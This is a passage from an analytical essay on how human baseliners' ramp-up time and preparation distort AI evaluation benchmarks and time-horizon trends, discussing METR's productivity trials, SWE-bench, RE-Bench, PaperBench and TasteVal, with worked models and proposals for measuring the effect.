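The 19% slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025 and probably no longer holds. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment that began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in total. The design was similar, but developers were paid $50 an hour and many used agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

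| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| The ten who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| The 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

If familiarity alone had caused the slowdown with AI in early 2025, the slowdown should have persisted among the ten returning developers, who still had years of experience with their projects. Instead, their estimate moved from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up, which suggests that better tools can outweigh the tools' disadvantage of not knowing the project. However, the new interval includes zero, and these ten may not be typical of the original 16.

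METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, also found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

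Most of these problems would hide the tasks and people that benefit most, so METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, supports this. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, which are presumably the kind they were most inclined to hold back.

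The follow-up doesn't settle whether AI helps less on familiar code. After the first trial, METR suggested that small new projects might see large gains. For the follow-up, it recruited 47 new developers from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer, yet their estimated speedup was smaller than the returning developers'. Because the intervals for the two estimates overlap almost completely and the groups differed in many other ways, this is only weak evidence against the idea that familiarity with a large, old project limits how much AI helps.

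### Do these results apply to machine learning research?

METR's internal issues are somewhat similar to research work. The repository holds an analysis pipeline that fits curves, draws plots and estimates uncertainty, which is typical of the code that machine learning researchers write for themselves. Such code often has few comments and a handful of users who remember how it works, so newcomers may be at a greater disadvantage than in a well-documented public project.

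The tasks were mostly chores, though. Of the issues with a contractor time, only Issue 8 clearly needed some statistical judgement. The first part of Issue 9 took a maintainer almost four hours, about half the length of a RE-Bench task, but there is no contractor time for it. The experiment doesn't measure an insider's advantage on a full day's research.

Waiting for training runs probably makes the ratio of newcomers' time to insiders' time smaller in research. Suppose an insider's eight-hour task is five hours of work and three hours of waiting for training runs. A newcomer who takes twice as long over the work but waits just as long finishes in 13 hours, or 1.6 times the insider's total. Knowing the project's history can make the ratio larger, because an insider can skip a whole training run on an idea the team has already ruled out.

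The tasks in the 2025 trial were further from research. METR asked developers to split up anything they expected to take more than two hours, and several said that their issues were among the smaller ones they normally work on. The developers also knew roughly what a good solution would look like before they began. Researchers often don't, and in a new line of research even someone who wrote the codebase may have little relevant experience.

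A more recent METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), did use a research engineering task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, which is also the goal of one of the RE-Bench tasks. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

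The pilot compared AI models rather than levels of familiarity, but its result matters for any human baseline that allows AI tools. Switching models saved 3.6 hours of an eight-hour attempt, more than twice the largest time difference between a contractor and a maintainer on METR's own issues. A baseline from people using last year's model may be out of date even if they knew the code as well as the baseline required. The same design could measure the effect of familiarity directly if every participant used the same model and a randomly chosen half spent a week with the script beforehand.

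## How does ramp-up time change the human result?

However long it lasts, ramp-up time makes newcomers take longer to finish tasks and lowers their scores when they have a fixed amount of time. How much this matters depends on what people use the human baseline for. Doubling every human time leaves the trend in time horizons unchanged, but adding a few minutes to each task can change it.

A simple model makes this easier to see. It is only an illustration, and METR doesn't use it. Let $F$ be a baseliner's ramp-up time and $w$ the time that the productive work takes. On a timed task, the human baseline is

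$$T = F + w$$

Someone who ramps up once and then does $n$ similar tasks in the same project averages only $F/n + w$ per task, for the same reason as the project member in the earlier example.

With a fixed time budget $B$, a baseliner who spends $F$ on ramp-up has $B - F$ left for productive work, and the score depends on that remainder. One hour of ramp-up takes half of a two-hour budget but only an eighth of an eight-hour one.

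The number of points lost to an hour of ramp-up depends on how scores rise with time. If every productive hour adds 10 points, losing an hour lowers the score by 10 points in both a two-hour and an eight-hour attempt. If every doubling of productive time adds 10 points, it lowers the score by 10 points in a two-hour attempt but only about 2 in an eight-hour one. Diminishing returns like these seem more likely in research engineering, since people usually try the easy improvements first. A baseliner who has run out of ideas by the sixth hour of an eight-hour attempt loses no points.

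### Why a fixed ramp-up time distorts growth

Suppose the amount of productive work an agent can do with a 50% chance of success grows from 10 to 80 minutes, which is three doublings. If baseliners also need 10 minutes of ramp-up on every task, the measured horizon grows from 20 to 90 minutes, which is only 2.17 doublings.

The table follows this example step by step. It assumes the agent's real ability doubles every 207 days, the doubling time Kwa and colleagues estimated for time horizons from 2019 to early 2025.

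| Work the agent can do | Measured horizon | Apparent doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 20 min | – |
| 20 min | 30 min | 354 days |
| 40 min | 50 min | 281 days |
| 80 min | 90 min | 244 days |

Real progress in this example is steady, but measured progress looks slow at first and then seems to speed up as the 10 minutes become a smaller share of the human time. In general, the measured growth rate is the real rate multiplied by $w/(F+w)$, the share of the human time spent on productive work.

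METR's measured doubling times have become shorter. With its January 2026 task suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Ramp-up time might explain a little of this acceleration. On that suite, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or 6.5 doublings. If every human time included two minutes of ramp-up, the work itself would have grown from 1.5 to 318 minutes, or 7.7 doublings.

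Nearly all of that missing growth comes before OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 121 minutes. Subtracting two minutes barely changes the growth from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5. A small fixed ramp-up time can therefore make early progress look too slow, but it can't make progress look fast among models with horizons longer than an hour.

The very short SWAA tasks complicate this, because METR's times for them exclude ramp-up. A model that moves from 30-second SWAA tasks to 10-minute HCAST tasks gets credit for the ramp-up as well as the extra work, so growth looks too fast at that point. Kwa and colleagues report a jump in success rates between the two task sets, but many SWAA tasks are multiple-choice questions and HCAST tasks are not, so the jump may have nothing to do with ramp-up.

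### Does ramp-up explain the flat stretch?

A constant ramp-up time would not explain why Nguyen and Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If ramp-up always takes 5 minutes, a 6-minute task contains 1 minute of work and a 30-minute task contains 25. The work grows 25-fold while the human time grows only fivefold, so difficulty should rise steeply.

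Ramp-up time that varies from task to task is a better explanation. In METR's recordings, reading the instructions and submitting took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time on short tasks. One 10-minute task could then contain 7.5 minutes of work and another only 2.5, which would make human time a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian don't test this explanation. They assume that human time is well measured and means the same thing on every task.

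Whatever the cause, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### How robust is the long-run trend?

Fairly large errors in the human times can have little effect on the long-run doubling time. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR explains that this is because the tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Suppose ramp-up makes the shortest tasks look twice as long as they are and has no effect on the longest. The measured range then shrinks from 13 doublings to 12, and the estimated doubling time comes out about 8% too long. In the earlier example, ramp-up hid more than a quarter of the growth because the range covered only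 three doublings.

ErnestScribbler's recalculation supports this. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, though individual models' horizons changed a lot. The variations allowed for uncertain human times and failed attempts, but not specifically for ramp-up. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test what would happen if METR had tended to give harder tasks to stronger baseliners. Those people would presumably both ramp up and work faster, so the hard tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, which could change the doubling time.

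Recent trends depend more on the longest tasks, and most of those have estimated rather than measured human times. METR's January note relays a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, that a systematic error in these estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Ramp-up time could cause such an error. If the estimators imagine someone who already knows the code, while the times for shorter tasks come from newcomers, long tasks will look too short and recent progress too slow. Recent progress will look too fast if they instead overestimate how long a newcomer would take to learn the code.

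When METR switched to its January 2026 suite, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the human time estimates of 26 others. The time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so this change isn't evidence about ramp-up. But human times that are too long for only the shortest or only the longest tasks would tilt the trend in the same way.

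### What if newcomers are slower by a constant factor?

Now suppose that newcomers take $m$ times as long as insiders on every task, however long it is. Every horizon measured with newcomers is then $m$ times as long as it would be with insiders. The doubling time is the same for both, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow. What changes is the date on which agents reach a given horizon. With a doubling time of $D$, they reach it later on the insiders' scale by

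$$\text{delay} = D \log_2 m$$

The contractors on METR's own issues took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The delay that corresponds to those factors has become shorter as the measured doubling time has fallen:

| Doubling time | Delay for a factor of 5 | Delay for a factor of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (2019 to early 2025, original suite) | 16 months | 28 months |
| 131 days (since 2023, January 2026 suite) | 10 months | 18 months |
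| 89 days (since 2024, January 2026 suite) | 7 months | 12 months |

For example, suppose an agent can now do tasks that take a newcomer eight hours. If newcomers are five times slower than insiders and horizons double every 131 days, agents will be able to do tasks that take an insider eight hours about 10 months from now.

These delays assume a constant factor. A rule that adds about 80 minutes to every task fits the same issues at least as well. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would be 240 minutes on the insiders' scale, and the delay would be less than two months at a doubling time of 131 days. Dividing by 5 to 18 instead gives an insider horizon of 18 to 64 minutes. Neither rule was derived from self-contained tasks like those in METR's suite, where an insider's advantage should be smaller.

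For long-range forecasts, an error in the doubling time matters much more than a constant-factor error in the horizons. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1's 39-minute horizon and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, about 4.8 years after o1's release. If all the horizons were really half as long, that would add only 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

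A constant factor matters more to someone who wants to know what an agent can do today. METR says its human times are probably too long, because both the baseliners and the agents have much less context than professionals doing equivalent work in their jobs. It warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

Greater skill has the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would shorten the human times. METR added in its January note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. Whether a human time is too long therefore depends on whom it is supposed to represent. An average engineer who knows the project might well take as long as an excellent engineer who doesn't.

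The method of averaging attempts also changes how much ramp-up time affects the human result. The geometric mean gives less weight than the arithmetic mean to someone who struggled with the code for hours. METR's note estimates that human times would be about 25% longer on average with the arithmetic mean.

### SWE-bench Verified and the imagined engineer

Leaving most of the ramp-up out of human times can shorten the doubling time calculated for model horizons. SWE-bench Verified's time estimates assume an engineer who already has a few hours' experience with the codebase. When Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from these estimates, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

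The people who labelled the tasks had only chosen a range for each one, such as "less than 15 minutes" or "1 to 4 hours". Kwa and colleagues turned each range into a single number by taking the geometric mean of its two ends. They then compared two of these numbers with the times of contractors who were new to the code:

| Range | Time used for the horizon | Contractors' average time | Ratio | Difference |
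|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 15 minutes (4 tasks) | 3.9 min | 32.9 min | 8.4 | 29 min |
| 1 to 4 hours (2 tasks) | 120 min | 131.6 min | 1.1 | 12 min |

The estimates are far too short for newcomers on the easiest tasks but about right on the longer ones. Weaker models mostly succeed on easy tasks, so their measured horizons are too short, which makes later progress look faster. Kwa and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the 70-day figure. In the earlier example, adding ramp-up time to every task had the opposite effect and made growth look slower.

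Adding the same number of minutes to every SWE-bench horizon gives a rough estimate of how much ramp-up time would explain the difference. With nine minutes added, growth from the first model in the table below to the last is the same as on METR's tasks.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench horizon plus 9 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min | 10 min |
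| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min | 10 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 15 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | 18.2 min | 5.9 min | 15 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29.0 min | 16.9 min | 26 min |
| o1 | 39.2 min | 51.2 min | 60 min |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the time horizon doubles 2.6 times on METR's tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified. Adding nine minutes of ramp-up time to the human times on SWE-bench Verified removes this difference. It also brings the other four models' horizons there fairly close to their horizons on METR's tasks.

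This doesn't prove that ramp-up is the cause, because nine minutes was chosen to make the growth match. Using the contractors' extra 29 minutes on the easiest tasks instead would overcorrect, leaving only 1.4 doublings. The two shortest SWE-bench horizons are also unreliable, since they are well below 3.9 minutes, the shortest time that Kwa and colleagues assigned to any task in the benchmark. That figure comes from treating "less than 15 minutes" as 1 to 15 minutes, and a range of 5 to 15 minutes would have given 8.7 minutes.

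Still, the comparison shows that a few minutes can matter a lot when horizons are this short, but nine minutes per task would have almost no effect on the trend once horizons reach several hours.

### What happens when failed attempts disappear?

Ramp-up makes human times longer, but leaving out failed attempts makes them shorter. METR's HCAST times, for example, come only from the 286 successful attempts out of about 460.

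Ramp-up can itself cause these failures. Suppose a task needs five hours of productive work and the limit is eight hours. Half the baseliners need one hour of ramp-up, and the other half need four. The quicker half finish in six hours, but the slower half run out of time because they would need nine. The evaluator records a human time of six hours, although the average baseliner would need seven and a half. Ramp-up averages two and a half hours across all baseliners, but the recorded time includes only one hour of it.

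One remedy is survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for data in which some events haven't happened when observation stops. If a baseliner gives up after five hours, the analyst treats this as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. METR accepts in its January note that this would make its human times longer. It didn't use the method because someone who leaves after 20 minutes for a better-paid task, for example, provides little evidence of how long the first task takes.

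METR's baseliners failed so often that their own time horizon was only about an hour and a half, even though they could be paid for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues, who calculated this horizon the same way as for an AI model, consider it artificially low because of the payment scheme. Ramp-up may have contributed, since a person who is still lost after an hour has good reason to try another task.

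ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts makes the models' horizons 28% to 47% longer. This gives a rough estimate of how much ramp-up would cancel the effect. If the full human time is 28% longer than the recorded time, the recorded time is 78% of the full time, and it would equal the productive work alone if ramp-up took the other 22%. If the full time is 47% longer, ramp-up would have to take 32% of it. Shares of that size are plausible for short tasks, but nobody has measured them on long ones.

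The two errors probably don't cancel on individual tasks. Reading instructions matters most on short tasks, which therefore tend to look too long, while failed attempts are most common on long tasks, which tend to look too short. Both errors narrow the range of human times and so make progress look slower than it is, even though they have opposite effects on the average. Kwa and colleagues say that failed attempts may lead them to underestimate the pace of improvement.

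This argument weakens if ramp-up grows with the length of the task. A large codebase in a long research task could take hours to understand, and the human time for that task might then be too long even though it leaves out failed attempts.

### How ramp-up lowers the pass mark

On HCAST, METR set the target score before timing anyone, so a baseliner's ramp-up makes the recorded time longer but doesn't change what an agent has to achieve. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for about eight hours. If they lose time to ramp-up, the mark falls and agents can pass more easily.

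Suppose every productive hour on a task adds 10 points. People who knew the code would score 80 in eight hours. Newcomers who need two hours of ramp-up score 60, and that becomes the pass mark. An agent that scores 70 passes, although it would have failed against people who knew the code. METR still counts the task as eight hours long, so the pass adds to the evidence that the agent can do eight-hour tasks, even though someone who knew the code could have reached 60 points in six hours.

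Ramp-up therefore lengthens agents' horizons under both designs, because it lengthens the human times on HCAST and lowers the pass marks on RE-Bench. An evaluator could correct the RE-Bench result by raising the mark to 80 or by counting the task as six hours long, but either correction requires knowing the ramp-up time.

One very low score can also pull down a pass mark based on an average. If four baseliners score 70 and a fifth scores 0 because the training script never runs, the average is 56, while the median is still 70. RE-Bench's rule excludes people who gave up after an hour or two, but it includes anyone who struggled with the machine for eight hours. Kwa and colleagues point out that RE-Bench baseliners could use AI tools, which may have caused the opposite error by raising their scores.

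Small changes in the pass mark can have large effects because Kwa and colleagues count each agent's attempt as either a pass or a failure. An agent that always scores between 55 and 65 passes about half the time with a pass mark of 60 and never with a pass mark of 70. When they used the agents' actual scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was nearly two hours, about twice METR's usual estimate. They think that figure is too high, because averaging half the available points on a task is easier than matching people half the time.

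RE-Bench's pass marks have little influence on METR's overall trend, since RE-Bench supplied only 7 of the 170 tasks in the original suite. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis without it, their results were largely unchanged. The marks matter much more for claims about machine learning research. In the 2025 paper, o3 reached the human average in 40% of its RE-Bench attempts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4%. Both percentages would presumably have been lower if the baseliners had already known the code, but there is no way to tell by how much without their ramp-up times.

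## How do evaluations prepare their baseliners?

Evaluators can keep some ramp-up time out of the human result by preparing baseliners before the clock starts, using methods such as general instructions, a practice task or paid time to read about the field. In practice, they provide very little preparation. METR doesn't count time spent on the general instructions for its shortest tasks, and one recent benchmark paid experts to read for up to 16 hours. In other evaluations, the clock usually starts when the baseliner first sees the task.

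### What do METR's baseliners get?

For SWAA, Kwa and colleagues started the clock only after METR's staff had read the general instructions. The staff had one guess at each multiple-choice question, but could retry fill-in-the-blank questions until they answered correctly or skipped them.

METR also prepared the AI models for SWAA by giving them a prompt with a few worked examples, which it had developed on a separate set of tasks. Neither the baseliners nor the models therefore had to learn the format during the measured part.

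On HCAST and RE-Bench, baseliners get broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents. HCAST instructions range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and the starting files usually include code, data and documentation. Kwa and colleagues mention no practice task or reading period before the timed attempt. Humans and agents are nominally treated equally, but the human result also reflects whatever a person has to learn about the environment.

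Some of these baseliners had probably seen the task format before. METR drew on one pool of contractors for both task sets and noted that people gave up on some tasks to earn more on others, which implies that many did several. Someone on their tenth HCAST task already knows how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues don't report how many tasks each person did or in what order, so readers can't tell how much this practice affected the human times.

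### What do other benchmarks provide?

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate recent machine learning papers by writing all the code from scratch. For comparison, they recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning and had passed a technical test. They made three attempts at each of four papers. Their instructions were almost the same as the agents', with an added explanation of how to set up their virtual machine and how much work the team expected.

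Starace and colleagues mention no practice replication or advance reading, but they matched each baseliner with papers that person felt most confident about replicating, so many probably already knew the subfield. Eight people made twelve attempts, so at least one person attempted more than one paper and knew the format by the later attempt.

Participants in PaperBench worked part-time and recorded their active hours. The best performer on each paper worked for up to four weeks. The recorded hours included reading the paper, and Starace and colleagues suggest this may be why human scores rose slowly at first. The hours also included experiments that ran overnight, which put participants at a disadvantage, but presumably not time spent thinking about the problem between sessions, which helped them.

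*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity challenges that people answer with a Python script, has simpler rules. Before seeing any challenge, baseliners read a page of general instructions, which included a promise that pay wouldn't depend on the time taken. They then had up to five hours for each challenge and reported their own times. METR's bonus for being faster than other baseliners might tempt people to skim the documentation, and a flat fee avoids that.

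*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) measures how efficiently agents operate text-based programs in a terminal. Six experienced programmers who had not helped design the tasks did all 84 of them. Timing ran from the first screen to submission.

| Evaluation | Before the clock starts | What the clock counts | Likely effect on the human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST and RE-Bench, from METR | No preparation mentioned | The whole attempt | Ramp-up counts against people |
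| SWAA, from METR | General instructions | Reading the question and answering | Little ramp-up left |
| PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues | A paper the person feels confident about | Active hours plus unattended runs | Reading counts against people, but they can think between sessions |
| *ABC-Bench* | General instructions | Self-reported time, up to five hours | Getting to know the challenge counts against people |
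| *Beyond Task Completion* | Nothing about the particular tasks | First screen to submission | Getting to know each program counts against people |

In some benchmarks, finding out what the task requires is part of the skill being measured. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can build an AI agent for a business. A simulated business user describes the job broadly and reveals details only when asked. Even Claude Opus 5 uncovered only 65% of the requirements. Fully briefing a baseliner on such a task would remove part of the test.

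Reporting standards may be one reason papers report so little about preparation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires evaluators to report at least how much time people had and what resources they could use. It warns that a poorly run human test can make the baseline artificially low and so overstate a model's risk. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for studies in which people judge the output of language systems, goes further with a separate question about training and practice, which covers even the explanation on an online tool's start page.

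### TasteVal and its paid reading time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has the most thorough preparation. It tests "experimental research taste", meaning skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results, through eight open-ended tasks typical of AI development, such as choosing data to pre-train a language model. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had research experience directly related to their task and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

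Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and wrote a short literature review. During this time they saw only a high-level summary of the problem, so they couldn't start on the actual data. At least two experts then attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best attempt on each task became the human baseline.

Experts and AI models both took the role of "Researcher" and described an experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 GPU and reported the results. The Researcher never saw the code. This setup removes most of the time needed to get used to unfamiliar code and machines, though people still have to understand the task and learn to write descriptions that the coding agent can follow.

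The budget also excludes some of the time people spend getting up to speed. Each run had 40 hours of computing within 120 hours of wall-clock time, and only time when the processor was busy counted towards the 40. An expert could spend a day reading the task description without using any computing time. People worked for a median of 67 hours, and no human run reached the wall-clock limit. However, badly chosen early experiments did use up computing time.

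#### What the experts still had to learn

An AI monitor checked every experiment description before the coding agent saw it and rejected those that were too vague or went into coding details. In the best human run on each task, people proposed about 49 experiments on average, and the monitor rejected 5.6 of them. Opus 5.5 averaged about one rejection every two runs. Three-quarters of the rejected human proposals were underspecified, and another tenth were incomplete descriptions submitted by accident.

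Across all human runs, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten processor hours than in the first ten. This looks like a practice effect. People seem to have been learning the format, which reading the research literature hadn't taught them, during the measured attempt. Part of the drop may be because late experiments are often small variations on earlier ones and are easier to describe.

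Jaffe and Sherburn don't treat rejections as clear evidence that the set-up held people back, because rejections used no computing time. But rejections took up the experts' working time, and a short practice session with the coding agent might have avoided many of them.

People also monitored the coding agent more closely than models did. An experiment could take hours with nothing visible in the training curves, so a separate AI model, the Liaison, answered questions about the agent's progress. People used it in all 24 human runs, asking a median of 28 questions. Models used it in only 69% of their runs, asking a median of four questions in those runs. The experts may have trusted an unfamiliar coding agent less, or they may have been deciding whether to stop an experiment early. In the best human runs, people cancelled 5.4 experiments on average, compared with 1.6 for Opus 5.5. Asking was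 also quick, with a median response time of 15 seconds.

#### Did the preparation help?

Opus 5.5 still did better than the best expert attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this with a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the experts needed to reach a score divided by the time the model needed. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that takes an expert 40. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also had multipliers above 1, but their intervals included 1.

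To explain all of Opus 5.5's lead, the experts' remaining unfamiliarity with the codebase would have to have wasted about 23 of their 40 hours of computing, if the average is treated as coming from a single task. At the lower end of the interval, five wasted hours would be enough. Some early experiments are useful even though they don't raise the score. In the strongest human runs, the experts used the first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

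Jaffe and Sherburn report no group of experts who skipped the 4 to 16 hours of reading, so the study can't show how much it helped. Comparing people who read for 4 hours with those who read for 16 wouldn't show this either, unless the researchers had assigned the hours at random.

A similar test on a model required Opus 5.0 to generate at least 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of thinking and output before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. The model searched the literature much more widely and was 1.38 times as efficient as in the normal set-up, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. The requirement also made the model think more in general, so any gain might not come from the reading.

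They also tested whether splitting the work between a Researcher and a coding agent held models back. Opus 4.8 did about equally well either way, with a multiplier of 0.80 when it wrote its own code and 0.84 when the work was split. They did not run this test with people, and some experts might have preferred to see the code.

### Why do user studies let people practise first?

Researchers in human-computer interaction routinely let participants practise before measuring their performance. In *LipCoder* (2026), a study of a tool for programming by voice, participants attended a training session on both the new tool and the ordinary one before six timed tasks. In *ErgoGlide* (2026), which tests a wearable trackball for typing in virtual reality, participants practised for ten minutes and rested for ten before each measured session. Economists do this too, as in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*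 (2025), where over 500 people did a monitored practice attempt with their assigned AI model before tasks that took about 26 minutes each.

These researchers usually want to compare tools. If people already know one tool, the time they spend learning the other would make it look worse than it is. This matters more for short tasks, because ten minutes of learning would take up most of a 15-minute task like those in *LipCoder*.

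In an AI evaluation, how much practice makes sense depends on the person the human baseline is supposed to represent. METR's reference human, in Barnes's description, already knows the core tools and techniques but has never seen the project. A practice task in the same environment would bring a recruited baseliner closer to that person, and so would an hour with DVC, the data-tracking tool that confused METR's contractors. An hour with the project's code would give the baseliner knowledge that the reference human lacks. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent could replace a current team member would need to give baseliners that knowledge, which would probably take much longer than an hour.

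### What does preparation cost?

Money is the most obvious cost. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining, not counting the infrastructure. The paper's baselines took 2,529 hours. One hour of paid preparation before each of the 558 HCAST and RE-Bench attempts would have added 22% to those hours.

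TasteVal's preparation cost more per person. At the experts' average pay of $119 an hour, 4 to 16 hours of reading cost $476 to $1,904. An entire Opus 5.5 run cost less than that, at $282 on average, while a human run cost $9,123.

Preparation can also give away part of the task. A tour of the machine is harmless, but if the task is to find a bug, anyone who sees the code in advance can start looking for it. Practising on a similar task has the same problem. One family of HCAST tasks includes making a small crossword and then a larger one, and someone who has made the small one has already worked out much of the method. Marking criteria can help too. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), participants had to reproduce a map by programming it, and the experimenters kept the marking rubric secret because they suspected it would help people break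 the task into steps.

Practice effects become a problem when the same people do many tasks, because people remember earlier tasks, while an agent normally starts each one with no memory of the others. *Beyond Task Completion* therefore shuffled the task order and avoided putting tasks from the same codebase together. This limits what people can carry over between tasks, but they still get better at using the test program as they go. Participants also retried failed tasks until they passed them all, and a second attempt benefits from the first. *ABC-Bench* asked people to do its challenges in a particular order, which could make the later ones look easier than they are.

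#### Should agents get the same preparation?

If people get 16 hours to read about a field, it seems fair to give agents an equivalent, but it's hard to say what that would be. In *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts and AI models predicted the results of scientific experiments, first without background information and then with the same information for both groups. It is easy to give both sides the same information when it fits on a page. For open-ended reading, an evaluator could match the time, the budget or the documents, but an agent would read far more than a person in the same time.

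Agents also get preparation that people don't. Evaluators try out prompts and adjust the software around the model before the final runs. When Starace and colleagues changed o1's prompts and stopped it from ending early, its average PaperBench score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. They don't describe any similar tuning of the instructions for people. Preparation is only one of several differences, though, and joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that PaperBench gave people four times as much time as the agents.

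Changing the rules partway through a series of measurements makes the results harder to compare. According to METR, different conventions for human times could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, so consistency matters most. If METR started preparing baseliners for new tasks only, the new human times would be shorter than the old ones even for equally difficult tasks.

### How could an evaluator measure the effect?

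The most direct test would randomly assign baseliners to prepare or to start straight away, then give both groups the same task. *GazePrinter* (2026) ran a similar test, splitting newcomers to a codebase into two groups and showing one group where experts had looked in the code. This made no significant difference to time, score or reported mental effort. However, the control group's scores on the first task averaged 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

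Research tasks have the same problem, because people's times vary so much. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of their times and $\delta$ is the effect of preparation on the same scale. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data suggests that times typically vary by a factor of about 2.3, which gives a $\sigma$ of 0.83 if that factor is one standard deviation. If preparation halved the time, 23 people per group would be enough. If it saved only 20%, each group would need about 220. With eight-hour tasks, that would be around 3,500 hours of work, more than all of METR's baselines for the 2025 paper.

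Balancing the groups by skill would reduce these numbers. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) did this in an experiment with 134 industrial decision-makers. It measured each person's data literacy beforehand, then used the scores to balance the groups and adjust the results. Researchers evaluating AI could do the same with a short coding test.

Another option is to test the same person with and without preparation, as Sehwag and colleagues did when they gave their experts the background information for a second round. For the AI models, information chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3% on average. By the second round, though, people have already thought about the question once. A control group that answers twice without new information would show how much of any improvement comes from answering again. This design also works much better for a prediction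 than for an eight-hour coding task, where the second attempt would start from a finished solution.

#### A second task in the same codebase

Giving baseliners a second, different task avoids that problem and can separate knowledge of the codebase from knowledge of the test format. Let $w$ be the time for the task itself, including the reading everyone has to do. Let $f$ be the time a newcomer needs to learn the format and tools, and $c$ the time to learn the relevant code. Half the baseliners do their second task in the same codebase, and the other half do it in a new one.

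| Attempt | Expected time |
|---|---|
| First task | $w + f + c$ |
| Second task, new codebase | $w + c$ |
| Second task, same codebase | $w$ |

Suppose these averages are 8 hours, 7.5 hours and 6 hours. Learning the format then takes half an hour and learning the code takes an hour and a half. With a fixed time budget, the evaluator would compare scores in the same way.

This only works if the tasks are equally hard and need the same parts of the code. In *GazePrinter*, both groups scored lower on the second task than on the first, which would look like negative learning if the tasks were meant to be equal. *LipCoder* dealt with this by writing two parallel versions of each task, checking in three pilot tests that they were similar in difficulty, and varying which version people did with which tool. Tiredness is harder to control with research tasks, so the two attempts should be on separate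 days.

Adding a third and fourth task would show how quickly the benefit levels off. *ErgoGlide* did this for typing, with five sessions on separate days, but its participants typed the same 30 phrases every time. A research task can't be repeated like that, so the evaluator would need a series of comparable tasks in one codebase.

#### Time to a first valid result

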